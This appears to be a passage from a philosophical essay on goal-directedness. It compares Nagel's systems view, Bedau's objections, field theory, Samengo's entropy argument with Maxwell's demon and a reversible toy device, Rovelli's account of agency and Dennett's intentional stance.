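Nagel replied in 1977 that we should disregard any dependence that the system itself brings about and consider only whether the laws of nature alone would connect the variables. His example is the Watt governor of a steam engine, which has two weighted arms that spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms spread, and a linkage reduces the supply of steam. If someone unhitches the governor from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. Similarly, if someone cuts the thermostat's wire, the heater can be off in a room at 18 °C.

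The reply has some force, and a point about time also supports it. Nagel's condition concerns values at the *same* moment, whereas a system is state-determined if its present state fixes the *next* one. A system can meet both conditions. Suppose a gust of cold air takes the room from 20 to 18 °C in a few seconds, and the metal strip needs a minute to cool. For most of that minute, the room is at 18 °C but the heater is still off. Including the strip's temperature makes the description more detailed, yet it makes the air and the heater more independent. No influence passes instantly from one part of a device to another, so further detail will reveal more of these delays.

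Adding detail also creates the opposite difficulty. When a ball pushes on a bowl, the surface gives slightly and pushes back a tiny moment later. At the level of particles, physics allows any arrangement of positions to go with any set of velocities, in the bowl as much as in the thermostat. With enough detail, every system therefore has independent variables, the thermostat included, so the independence condition can separate thermostats from balls only under descriptions at a middle level, with variables such as "temperature" and "heater on". This fits the view that goal-directedness is relative to chosen variables, but it makes the choice more important than Nagel's definition suggests.

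Nagel admitted some of this relativity. He wrote that if the laws of nature included the link between governor and engine speed, nobody could describe the engine as goal-directed any more. Suppes reports that Nagel understood independence relative to *known* laws and regarded this as an honest admission about the state of science. In 1961 Nagel had already pointed out that people once saw a falling stone as seeking its natural place, and stopped when physics improved. He left open whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis, or whether the same system may count as either depending on the analyst's assumptions.

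If the definition refers to known laws, a steam engine could lose its goal merely because physicists discovered a new law, which would be odd. A defender can avoid this by dropping the word "known" and appealing to the laws themselves, but must still say which connections come from the laws and which come from how someone put the system together.

### Bedau's criticism

Bedau objects that a marble in a bowl meets Nagel's revised condition, just as the engine and governor do. If the bowl shatters, nothing returns the marble to its old position. The bowl's shape was part of the system's structure, and the laws of nature alone do not connect the marble's displacement with a force towards the middle.

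He also tries five other ways of reading or strengthening the requirement, and rejects them all.

| Proposed requirement | Bedau's case against it |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system. | A pendulum may hang from a rubber band whose length changes with the air temperature. |
| At least two independent forces restore the system. | Gravity and a magnet may both pull a steel bob back to the middle. |
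| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated. | Kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds to the blood and neither to the other. |
| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing ones. | Systems that plainly have goals fail, because their corrections match their disturbances. |
| The causal connection between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct. | The length of a pendulum could depend, by a long chain of causes, on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. |

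These cases are effective against the requirements as stated, but they leave room for a requirement that combines two ideas. Tugby reports the suggestion that goal-directed systems have distinct parts that make different contributions, whereas a ball is the same all through. We could require that a separate part *change its condition* in response to the disturbance, in a way that offsets it. The heater does this when it comes on. It is also still a heater, and can still be on or off, after someone cuts the wire. The bowl has no such part. The magnetic pendulum doesn't either, since the magnet is equally strong wherever the bob is, and the traffic on the bridge changes regardless of the bob's position.

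This revision in effect requires negative feedback, which Tugby thinks complements Nagel's condition. Bedau says in a note that accounts based on internal feedback face similar trouble, but the pendulum and marble examples in his paper don't establish this. A better objection is that the revision moves Nagel's account somewhat closer to the machinery view, because it now matters which parts compensate.

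Bedau himself thinks the marble is not goal-directed because nothing benefits from its behaviour. He imagines an animal with a marble-like body in a bowl-like organ that helps it keep its balance. This marble moves exactly as the original does, but its behaviour contributes to a goal, and Bedau thinks this is because it does the animal some good. He makes the same point about people who use a marble and bowl to measure how steady a surface is. He concludes that a system's causal dynamics cannot by themselves determine whether it is goal-directed.

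In Bedau's sense, something can be good for a thing only if that thing has interests of its own. Water is good for a plant, which can do well or badly. An inflow of water keeps the whirlpool in a bath going, but it is not good for the whirlpool, which has no interests. The value must also be real, or at least something a suitable person believed in or intended. Bedau does not accept people's interest in the outcome as a substitute. An undiscovered species can have goals that nobody cares about, and caring deeply about a marble doesn't give it a goal.

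A supporter of Nagel can reply that the animal has muscles and nerves that correct its posture, so the larger system also meets the systems requirements. Bedau answers that being part of something complicated is not enough, since a marble could be part of a solar system. He is right about that, but a solar system doesn't have parts that compensate the way muscles do, so the example doesn't separate value from compensation.

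Rosenblueth and Wiener described a weapon that, against its designer's wishes, is organised to kill innocent people and would pursue them round corners and through changes of weather. Nobody intended this or benefits from it. The weapon still certainly seems to be goal-directed, and if it is, a system can have a goal without being of value to anyone.

### Goals that a system never reaches

The systems discussed so far have mostly reached their goals, but the account also needs to cover failures. The natural way to do this is to define goal-directedness by what a system *would* do. Nagel slipped into this way of speaking about the blood when he said that the kidneys would have worked differently if there had been more water. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, examines how well this approach works.

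His main example comes from the philosopher Israel Scheffler. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse appears. We might say that the cat's goal is to catch a mouse because, if a mouse came out, the cat would pursue and catch it. But suppose that, just as the mouse came out, the owner would offer the cat salmon and the cat would forget the mouse. Then it is false that the cat would pursue and catch the mouse, even though it is crouching there to catch one.

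Philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to define dispositions such as fragility. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a machine that cuts off the power whenever a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live now, yet no current would flow if a conductor touched it. David Lewis proposed asking instead what would happen if the thing kept its relevant inner properties for long enough. This also solves the problem of the cat and the salmon, because we ask only about cases in which the cat stays interested in the mouse.

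Other cases still count against the repaired definition. A hawk may always miss its kill because its prey cast confusing shadows, though nothing inside the hawk changes. Scheffler's cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it is not crouching there for cream. One could add to the definition that the outcome must follow "if there are no obstacles". Tugby points out that the definition becomes trivial if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, and that no one could list all the obstacles.

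Nagel's method offers a partial solution that Tugby does not consider. An engineer who names the outside temperature as the disturbance, and gives its range as −5 to 21 °C, does not need a clause about obstacles, because a brick hitting the thermostat is not a listed disturbance. But the resulting claim concerns only the listed variables. For a cat, nobody knows what the right list would be, and a list that includes cream leads to a different answer from one that leaves it out.

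Tugby prefers to reverse the explanation. Goal-directedness may be a real property of a system that makes facts about what the system would do true, rather than consisting in those facts. He suggests it could be a kind of disposition, or *power*, such as the power of salt to dissolve. On this approach, the cat has the property all along, and salmon, shadows and cream affect only whether it shows.

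This explains more than a bare list of "would" statements, but it gives up Nagel's aim of defining goals without goal-like notions, because many philosophers who believe in powers take them to be directed towards their effects. It also seems unnecessary for the thermostat, because the wiring, the heater's strength and the rate of heat loss already determine what would happen in the room at 0 °C. And if salt is directed towards dissolving, a ball on a slope is presumably directed downhill. To say what is special about cats and thermostats, Tugby still has to appeal to the plastic and persistent organisation that Nagel described.

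### Direction from outside the system

Nagel treats the environment mainly as a source of disturbances, but in the *field theory* of the biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock, the environment directs things towards their goals. It does so through a field, which is a physical structure that surrounds a thing and is much larger than it. McShea and Babcock use the word broadly enough to include a chemical gradient, the sound around a ship and even an advertising campaign.

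Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, illustrate this view with a bacterium that moves towards food. The bacterium swims straight for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It swims straight for longer when it is heading towards more food, so on average it climbs the food gradient. The bacterium's inner machinery detects the gradient and drives its tail, but Babcock and McShea argue that nothing inside it contains information about where the food is, so without the gradient the bacterium has no direction to follow.

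The field also explains why plasticity and persistence occur. Because the gradient covers a large area, the bacterium can start anywhere in it (plasticity) and find its way again after bumping into a grain of sand (persistence). Babcock and McShea therefore regard Nagel's two properties as signs of goal-directedness, not as its definition. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock 2024) gives a larger-scale example. A dung beetle rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it, and uses the Milky Way to stay on course over rough ground.

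This theory accommodates failure more easily. A torpedo may snag on kelp, or a current may carry it away from the sound of the ship, because ordinary causes compete with the field. Babcock and McShea call this freedom from the field, and they think a goal requires no other kind of freedom, so every movement can have a full physical explanation. They compare a goal-directed object to a helium atom in a drifting balloon, which goes wherever the balloon goes but can be anywhere inside it.

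Field theory usefully corrects the habit of looking only inside the device. The range from −5 to 21 °C already showed that a fact about the thermostat can depend on the walls and the weather. But Babcock and McShea count gravity as a field that directs a billiard ball into a pocket, so their theory includes what Nagel tried to exclude. They also overstate their case by saying that direction is always external. Thermostats with different dial settings respond differently to the same warm air, and bacteria swim up a gradient of some chemicals and down a gradient of others. A bacterium's own chemistry determines which way it swims along the gradient.

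## The view that goals come from what a description leaves out

The third of the four views is that a system seems to pursue a goal only because its description omits something, and that a complete description would contain no goals. The view draws on an argument about hidden variables, which Ashby made about memory, and on the reversibility of the basic laws of physics.

### Two observers of the same box

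Ashby imagines a box with two parts, A and Z, and an input I that acts on both. Part A shows a certain behaviour B only if the input is at α while Z is in state *y*, and Z is in that state only if the input was at a different value, μ, one step earlier.

Observer One can see the input and both parts, and reports that when the input is at α, B appears exactly when Z is in state *y*. Observer Two cannot see Z. Suppose the input reaches α from μ in one run and from some third value in another, and part A looks the same in both when α arrives. B appears in the first run but not in the second, so Two can't predict it from the present input and A alone, just as nobody could predict the pendulum from its angle. Two then looks further back and finds a rule that always works: B appears when the input was at μ a step ago and is at α now.

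Observer One can say that the box has no memory, because its present state fully accounts for B, while Observer Two can say that it must have one, because its past affects its behaviour. Ashby holds that both can be right, because One is describing a system made up of I, A and Z, and Two is describing a system made up of only I and A. His general rule is that if hiding part of a determinate system makes it unpredictable, an observer may be able to predict it again by taking its history into account.

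Ashby's next example is a calculator that produces a 1 if a certain spot on its magnetic tape has positive magnetisation and a 2 if it has negative. The magnetisation depends on whether the operator closed a switch ten minutes ago. Someone who can see the tape can predict the result from it, but someone who can't has to ask about the switch, and will insist that the machine has a memory. Ashby thinks the same is true of animals. When a friend's dog cringes at a passing car, the friend explains that a car ran over the dog six months ago. We refer to the accident because we cannot see the current state of the dog's brain.

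Ashby concludes that memory is "not a wholly objective property of a system" but a relation between a system and an observer, which changes with what the observer can see. He is not entirely consistent about how objective memory is. He calls it a concept that observers invoke to fill a gap in what they can see, but a few lines later says that memory in the brain is "only partly objective".

Ashby says much less about foresight and intelligence. A conjuring trick looks miraculous because the audience cannot see everything that matters, and he thinks some of the brain's powers may seem miraculous for the same reason. He does not say that foresight would disappear if we could see the whole brain, and he does not mention goals here.

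Even in the case of memory, the two observers are not quite equal. Observer One can see the tape, which an engineer would call the memory, so One doesn't need to mention the past, though a trace of it is still stored there. Observer Two's method works only if the earlier input exactly matches the present state of the hidden part. If a stray magnet reverses the spot on the tape after the operator has closed the switch, the calculator will produce a 2. Observer One will expect this from watching the tape, but Observer Two, who asked about the switch, will not.

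### From many starts to one end

Samengo makes a similar argument about goals, but bases it on physics. In her examples, too, many starting points lead to one end state. When a cell copies its DNA, the building blocks may be anywhere in the surrounding fluid, and they end up in one particular sequence. Similarly, we would have to see a car reach a destination from various places and in varying traffic, not just once, to conclude that it drives itself there.

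She expresses this in terms of *entropy*, which measures how uncertain a system's state is. If a system has *n* equally likely states, its entropy is log₂ *n* bits, so it is 2 bits for four states and 0 for one. A process that takes many possible starting states to one end state therefore lowers the entropy. But reversible laws never merge two complete states, so the information about where the system started must have moved into variables that the description leaves out, either because they are too small to monitor or have left the system.

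Samengo compares these variables to the ones that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin added to computers designed to lose no information. The logical operation AND gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, so three of the four pairs of inputs give 0. If the four pairs are equally likely, the inputs have 2 bits of entropy and the output has only 0.81. A reversible computer has to store the other 1.19 bits in other variables. Fredkin supplied extra variables in a known state, which the computation fills with "garbage" needed only to keep the process reversible.

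Her main example is a gas with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell introduced in 1867 to sort fast molecules from slow ones. Samengo uses a simpler version, which *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) calls the pressure demon. Gas fills two chambers joined by a small hole, and the demon works a sliding door over the hole. It lets molecules through only from right to left, so all the gas ends up on the left.

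Four molecules can be distributed between the chambers in 16 ways at the start, which is 4 bits of entropy, and in one way at the end. If we leave the demon out of the system, the gas reaches the same condition from any start, and Samengo says it is rather accurate to describe the gas as wanting to shrink. But to work the door, the demon had to find out where each molecule was coming from, and its memory still holds that information. The 16 different starts have led to 16 different records, so if we include the demon in the system, the total entropy has not changed. Whether the events include a goal therefore depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary.

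Samengo thinks this is typical. She says plants grow because we use "plant" to mean the part that grows every spring and not the dirt it leaves on the ground in autumn. Similarly, she says a species improves because we don't count the corpses of the individuals that failed.

### A reversible device with sixteen states

A device small enough to write out in full makes the argument easier to check. It has two variables, *x* and *m*, each of which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. At every step,

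(*x*, *m*) → (*m* + 2, *x*),

where the addition starts again from 0 after 3, so that 3 + 2 = 1. The new *x* is the old *m* plus 2, and the new *m* is the old *x*. The rule is reversible, because the old *x* is now in *m* and subtracting 2 from the new *x* gives the old *m*. None of the 16 states has more than one predecessor.

Suppose *m* starts at 0 and *x* is equally likely to have any of its four values.

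| Start (*x*, *m*) | After one step | After two steps | After two steps, with *m* reset to 0 after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (3, 0) | (2, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |

After one step, *x* is 2 in every row, so its entropy has fallen from 2 bits to 0. The entropy of *m* has risen from 0 to 2 bits, because *m* now holds the starting value of *x*. The joint entropy is still 2 bits, because there are four possible pairs both before and after the step. An observer who can see only *x* would say the device brings *x* to 2 from any starting value.

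At the next step *x* scatters over all four values again. Two steps later the whole device returns to its starting state, and the cycle repeats forever. Any reversible device with a finite number of states must eventually return to its starting state if nothing outside interferes, so it can stay in a goal state only for a while, unless it began there and never leaves. *Defining optimization*, an essay on what counts as an optimising system, makes the related point that optimisation may be a temporary property of physical systems whose states eventually spread out over everything possible.

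If someone resets *m* to 0 after every step, *x* stays at 2. The first reset discards 2 bits, since *m* may have any of four values. Later resets discard nothing if nothing disturbs *x*, because *m* is then always 2 just before the reset. If something knocks *x* to a random value, the device brings it back to 2 in one step, and the next reset discards another 2 bits. So the device needs to discard information only to the extent that there are disturbances to correct.

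It also needs *m* to be in a known state. Since the new *x* is the old *m* plus 2, any uncertainty about *m* becomes uncertainty about *x*. If *m* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, *x* ends up at 2 or 3, with 1 bit of entropy left. If *m* is equally likely to have any of its four values, the step doesn't reduce the entropy of *x*.

The reset is not part of the reversible rule, because it takes four values of *m* to one. In a physical device, the information about which value *m* had must go somewhere else, usually into heat. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. This is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, so clearing the 2 bits in *m* would release at least 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues recount how long physicists took to trace this heat to erasure.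 Leo Szilard assumed that the demon must produce heat by measuring the molecules, and others agreed. Roger Penrose and later Charles Bennett showed that the unavoidable heat could come from erasing the demon's memory instead.

De Oliveira Junior and colleagues describe an experimental system that works in much the same way. A superconducting circuit with two energy levels replaces the gas, and a microwave cavity replaces the demon. A microwave pulse excites the cavity only if the circuit is in its lower level, so the cavity records the circuit's state. The circuit's entropy then falls while the record remains in the cavity, and resetting the cavity completes the cycle.

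Bennett showed that a reversible computer can clear its memory without this dissipation, but his method doesn't help with goals. The computer logs every step on a history tape, copies the answer to another tape, and then runs backwards until the history tape is blank and the original input is restored. This works if we only want the answer, but running *x* and *m* backwards puts *x* back where it started, and running the demon backwards lets the gas out again.

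Samengo infers that anything that keeps reaching its goal needs a supply of order and a way to get rid of waste. She calls this metabolism, in a broad sense that covers self-driving cars as well as animals. An animal takes in glucose and oxygen and gives out carbon dioxide, water and heat, whose particles can be arranged in many more ways.

Samengo slightly overstates one step, since the information does not always have to move. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, discuss a controller *c* that flips a variable *x* if *c* is 1 and leaves it alone if *c* is 0. Suppose *x* is 0 or 1 with equal probability and *c* already holds a copy of it. Then *x* always ends at 0, so its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, while the entropy of *c* stays at 1 bit. The joint entropy is 1 bit throughout, because *x* and *c* start as copies of the same bit. Daniel C, in *algorithmic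 thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, lists this as a third way to lower a system's entropy, besides heating the surroundings and filling up a memory. Samengo's argument still holds in this case, because it depends only on a variable other than *x* recording where *x* began, as *c* does.

### Which part is the agent

Despite its name, the demon doesn't need to be intelligent. It can be a machine, as long as the machine isn't too simple. As de Oliveira Junior and colleagues explain, the physicist Marian Smoluchowski showed that a tiny trapdoor would not sort molecules, because its own heat would make it jitter and let them through both ways. The trapdoor has nowhere to store the information.

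*Work and information processing in a solvable model of Maxwell's demon* (Mandal and Jarzynski, 2012) describes a mechanical demon that resembles a dial with three positions, A, B and C. Heat jostles the dial at random from one position to the next while a tape of 0s and 1s moves past it. The dial can go directly from C to A only by changing the nearest bit from 0 to 1, and directly from A back to C only by changing a 1 to a 0.

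If the tape is blank, with nothing but 0s, then each time a bit moves on as a 1, the dial has made one full clockwise turn that it can no longer undo. Over time it therefore turns clockwise, although nothing pushes it that way. If each bit stays long enough, half of them leave as 1s and the dial makes one turn for every two bits. It can then lift an attached weight using only heat from its surroundings. On a tape with equal numbers of 0s and 1s in random order, the dial makes no net turn on average and cannot lift anything. The blank tape is a resource that the device uses up, like the 0 in *m*.

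Mandal and Jarzynski point out that one can describe this engine in two ways. In one, the demon is active and writes on a passive tape. In the other, the tape's drift towards disorder drives the engine, and the demon only makes that drift possible. The equations are the same either way, which supports Samengo's claim that observers decide what to call the agent. But the equations also determine how many turns the dial makes for each blank bit, and that number doesn't depend on which description one chooses.

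The physicist Carlo Rovelli gives a more general account of why one part of the world counts as the agent. In *Agency in Physics* (2020), he says that agency is always a matter of disregarding physical links. Physicists often say that a gas warms up if someone compresses it. The effect on the gas is the same whether that "someone" is a person pushing a piston or the wind pushing a mass of air down a mountainside. The person and the wind are agents because the account begins with them and leaves out what made them push.

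Rovelli distinguishes several kinds of agent by what we ignore about them. A meteorite that hits the Moon is an *external* agent if we are studying the Moon's surface and do not care where the meteorite came from. A computer that controls a door is an *internal* agent, whose workings we could reconstruct. A man deciding whether to open the door is an *independent* agent, because his inner workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. Rovelli also allows for random agents, but sees no point in considering agents that break the laws of physics.

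Samengo and Rovelli both appeal to omitted variables, but they use them to explain opposite patterns. Samengo's agent reaches one end state from many starting states, and the variables left out of the description end up carrying the differences between those starting states. Rovelli's independent agent has one past but several possible futures, all compatible with what we could see beforehand, and the differences between those futures come from the variables left out.

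The device with *x* and *m* does both. At the first step, four different starting states lead to *x* = 2. At the second, an observer who sees only *x* sees it go from 2 to any of four values, as if it had chosen one. The 2 bits of information that this choice seems to create were already in *m*. This fits Rovelli's remark that agency is like memory with the roles exchanged, since in agency the system leaves a trace on the world instead of the world leaving one on the system.

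The parallel is imperfect, because Rovelli thinks that an independent agent's choice has to increase entropy. In his model of such a choice, a hot body occasionally touches a colder one with many parts and passes some heat to one of them. Which part receives the heat depends on microscopic details that the description omits. If there are eight parts, the outcome supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and the flow of heat must raise the entropy by more than that.

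The model explains well how a choice can be open in one description and settled in another. But the hot body isn't trying to heat any particular part, so the model has agency in Rovelli's sense but no goal. In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) classify his notion as weak and propose one midway between it and much stronger notions.

Rovelli's own example of a chess computer is awkward for the idea that agency consists in ignoring things. The computer picks a move by following rules, and he says that a description in terms of those rules is closed, meaning that it fully determines the move. This description leaves out the atoms, but they make no difference to which move the computer plays. If the computer is pursuing checkmate, it seems to do so because of the rules it follows, not because of what we ignore.

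This objection is weaker against Samengo's version, because the variables she says we leave out record how the system began and need not affect what it does next. If someone resets *m* after each step, we can predict the next *x* from *x* alone, since it is always 2. The description still determines the future, and leaves out only the information we would need to work out the past.

### Balls, bottles and economical prediction

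Samengo claims that entropy must fall in goal-directed behaviour and that, whenever a system's entropy falls, someone can ascribe a goal to it. On this view, a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl has a goal, because friction carries away the differences between its possible starting states as heat. So does a cup of coffee that cools to room temperature, if we record only its temperature.

She accepts this consequence, saying that any local drop in entropy, however trivial, seems to be enough. Others have done much the same. *The ground of optimization* uses a ball in a valley to illustrate a system that evolves towards a target from anywhere within a certain region. *Defining optimization* also counts such systems as optimisers, but describes agents as a more interesting class. It adds the harder case of a bottle of water. The cap keeps in water that could otherwise end up almost anywhere,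 yet hardly anyone would call the cap an optimiser.

It would be safer to treat lower entropy as a requirement for goal-directed systems, but not as what makes them goal-directed. Similarly, Touchette and Lloyd say that a controller must be able to limit a system's entropy, but that controlling the system takes more than this.

Even as a necessary condition, falling entropy needs careful wording. A casino's shuffling machine takes in new packs of cards, all in the same order, and puts each into an unpredictable order. The entropy of the order rises from 0 to as much as 226 bits, yet the machine seems at least as goal-directed as a ball in a bowl. Samengo could reply that we should use another variable, such as whether the pack is well mixed. If only some packs are well mixed when they go in, and all are when they come out, the entropy of that variable falls. But then we have to know what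 the machine is for before we can tell which entropy to calculate.

Samengo adds a condition that might exclude the ball. She says that when a system's entropy falls, observers ascribe goals to it only if they can see no source of the order, or if the source would take too much effort to describe. Nobody can track everything in a dog's brain, so it is simpler to say that the dog wants to bury its bone.

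Ascribing a goal must also yield good predictions. Suppose the demon stops working at weekends and leaves the hole open. The gas then spreads out, and with four molecules the chance of finding them all on the left at any moment is only one in 16. "The gas wants to shrink" is a good guide only on weekdays, so the observer needs a model that includes the day of the week. Samengo adds that people who see intentions behind everything will predict badly.

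This is sensible as an account of when people find it useful to talk of goals, but it doesn't distinguish a thermostat from a ball in a bowl. "It will end up at the bottom" is about the simplest prediction anyone could make about the ball, and it is nearly always right. The account excludes the ball because gravity and friction are an obvious source of its order. But the metal strip and the switch are just as obvious to a heating engineer, and three variables are enough to predict the room's temperature. By this test, a thermostat has a goal for a child who has never seen inside one, and no longer has one once the child learns how it works. Nagel's appeal to known laws had a similar defect.

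Samengo would not much mind that result, because she holds that agents are a mental construct of observers. But observers are physical systems too, and she says that ascribing goals is itself a goal-directed activity that brains evolved to perform. If goals exist only where an observer has left something out, then the observer's own goals must depend on another observer, or on the same one looking at itself. She prefers the second option, and describes a self with purposes as a compressed representation that a brain makes of itself, but she admits that she cannot complete this account. The regress means that "observers create goals" can't be the whole explanation of where goals come from, though it doesn't show that she is wrong.

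### Absent or only unmentioned

Samengo holds that the complete description of the world contains no goals, partly because when someone specifies the state of every particle, the total entropy is zero and stays zero, so it can't fall.

That is true, but the entropy is zero because someone has specified *one* state, which has little to do with how many variables the description contains. A person who leaves out *m* and knows that *x* starts at 1 is also certain of the state of *x* before and after the step. To see convergence, we must consider what would happen from many starting states, and we can do that with a complete description as well as with a partial one. The toy device's table covers many starts and includes both variables. Their joint entropy stays at 2 bits after one step, while the entropy of *x* falls from 2 bits to 0 as *x* converges on 2.

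Anyone who knows the rule can work this out. Ashby makes the same point about what people call emergent properties. A bacterium can reproduce itself, even though none of its amino acids can. This seems surprising if we consider only whether each amino acid reproduces. If we knew how each one responded to every force the others could exert on it, we could in principle predict that the whole would reproduce. He says no extra properties can emerge if we have complete knowledge of the parts and how they fit together.

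So the convergence of *x* is implicit in the full description of the toy device, just as a complete list of towns and their coordinates determines which town is furthest north without stating it. Samengo's argument establishes that in a closed, reversible system a goal state has to be a condition of part of the system, or a range of conditions, and that the differences between the starting conditions have to survive somewhere. This is weaker than the claim that nothing converges until somebody ignores the rest of the system.

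A defender of the third view can answer that someone still had to ask about *x*, since nothing in the rule marks *x* or *m* as the variable that matters. We could have asked about *m*, whose entropy rises from 0 to 2 bits, or about *x* + *m*, which keeps its 2 bits throughout. This is fair, but it concerns what we pay attention to rather than what we leave out, and it applies equally to the view that goal-directedness is a property of a system under chosen variables. If having a goal takes more than convergence, such as an internal description of the goal or some benefit to the system, then neither the full table nor the column for *x* shows that the system has one.

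Daniel C objects to another part of the argument, the idea that entropy depends on the observer. A demon with a finite memory can keep sorting molecules only while it has room for more records, and an onlooker's beliefs don't change how much room is left. Daniel C therefore prefers to measure the entropy of a single state by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. A memory containing a million 0s has low entropy by this measure, because a short program can print them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have no short program. A demon could compress the 0s and reuse the space, but not the coin tosses. The choice of programming language usually changes the length only slightly.

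This removes the observer's beliefs from the measure, but the observer still chooses the variables. The method starts by grouping the possible states of the world into coarse states and labelling each one, and the program has to print the label. In the toy device, the method makes the blankness of *m* objective once we have chosen *x* and *m*, but it does not determine that choice.

In some cases, a coarse description does create the appearance of settling down. Ashby gives an example with five states. State *h* leads to *k* and *k* back to *h*, while *m* leads to *l*, and *l* and *j* lead to each other. The machine never comes to rest, and where it starts determines which of two cycles it ends in. If we rename *m* as *s* and merge the other four states as *r*, then *s* leads to *r* and *r* stays as it is, so the machine always comes to rest in the same place. Ashby says that both statements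 are equally true because they are about different systems. The single end comes entirely from giving one name to four states between which the machine keeps moving. In the toy device with resets, by contrast, *x* has the same value in every row whether or not *m* is listed beside it.

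## The view that goals are patterns an observer uses to predict

On the fourth view, a thermostat has a goal to the extent that an observer can predict what it will do by assuming it has one. A householder can do this without ever having seen inside the thermostat. She assumes that it is trying to keep the room at about 20 °C and can tell how warm the room is, so she expects the heater to come on when someone opens a window on a cold day.

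Samengo also connects goals with useful prediction, but she thinks the complete description of the world contains no goals. Dennett, who did the most to develop the fourth view, holds that a goal can be an objective pattern even in a system that someone could predict particle by particle.

### Three stances

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting a thing's behaviour, which he calls stances. Someone taking the *physical stance* works out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. In principle this always works. A cook takes the physical stance when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner.

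Taking the *design stance* means assuming that a thing has a certain design and will behave as designed. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance doesn't help if the clock is broken or if extreme cold stops it from working as designed.

In the *intentional stance*, we treat something as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation. We then predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those wants if its beliefs were true. For example, we might predict that a chess computer will not take your knight because it knows that doing so would later lose it a rook, which it does not want. Dennett says the stance works even for lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking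 a second-best path.

By default, an observer using the strategy ascribes true beliefs about whatever the system has had the chance to learn. To ascribe a false belief, the observer has to explain how it arose. For example, if a candle warms the thermostat's metal strip in a cold room, we can say that the thermostat wrongly believes the room is warm, and predict that the heater will stay off. A householder who doesn't know about the candle will wrongly expect the heater to come on.

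In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. Yet *True Believers* calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one we can discern only by adopting the intentional strategy. To reconcile these claims, he must explain how something visible only from one point of view can be objective.

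### Patterns as short descriptions

Dennett (1991) gives such an account in *Real Patterns*, using pictures made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Listing every dot's colour takes 900 bits and works for any picture. But in the pattern he calls "bar code", every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so one short rule describes the whole picture.

If a program flips nine of the dots at random, we can give the rule and then list the exceptions. Each exception takes 10 bits, enough to pick out one dot from 900, so the list takes 90 bits. If the program flips a quarter of the dots, the list would take 2,250 bits, more than it takes to list every dot's colour, but a more efficient code takes only about 730. If the program flips each dot with a probability of one half, there is no pattern left, because no code is shorter on average than listing every colour.

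On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, even if no one has thought of that description. People see a bar code pattern at once, but few would notice it if they received the same dots as a string of digits. People's senses and interests therefore affect which patterns they notice, but not how far the data can be compressed.

Dennett's second example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either on or off. Each cell's state at the next tick depends on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell will be on, and with any other number it will be off. The grid has no other laws and no hidden variables.

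Some groups of five cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid, moving one cell every four ticks. Anyone who knows this can predict that a glider will be 100 cells further along after 400 ticks, if nothing gets in its way, without calculating the state of any cell. In principle, someone could build a computer out of gliders and other such groups and have it play chess, though the grid might need about ten trillion cells. An observer who figured out which groups of cells stood for which moves could predict what the grid would do next by working out White's best move.

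This example is a good test of the view that goals come from what a description leaves out. The observer can see every cell and knows the one rule they follow, yet describing the grid as playing chess still saves an enormous amount of work. That description ignores most of the detail, but whether anyone can ignore that much and still predict the next move depends on the grid.

The same pictures also bear on the machinery view. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in people's behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replies with another set of dot pictures, which he made by scattering dots around five centres and repeatedly sharpening the contrast. They look much like bar code, but no step contained the rule "ten black, ten white". Likewise, a device could be predictable as pursuing a goal even if no part of it described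 that goal, as with the torpedo that turns towards the louder side.

### Two patterns in one system

Different observers can find different patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the temperature of the model room when it is 5 °C outside. Jones always predicts 20 °C, plus or minus a degree. Brown also keeps track of when the heater last came on, and knows how long the room takes to warm up and cool down. Brown's predictions are more accurate but take more work, and Jones may win just as much by placing more bets. Dennett would count both patterns as real, because people can profit by betting on them. He says astrology fails this test because nobody has got rich by betting on its patterns.

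In that example, the two observers disagree only about how much detail to include. Dennett also considers two interpreters who ascribe different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Their predictions usually agree, and each dismisses their own mistakes as noise. Over many years they might predict equally well, without either finding a rule for when the other would be right. Dennett says that no deeper fact would then determine which beliefs were really Ella's, and that the choice of pattern would be up to the observer.

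### The Martian physicists

Dennett counts something as a believer only if we need the intentional stance to predict it reliably and in many situations. A lectern doesn't qualify, because we can predict it at least as well using physics as by attributing desires to it. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains that this criterion invites the objection that whether something has beliefs depends on who is predicting it.

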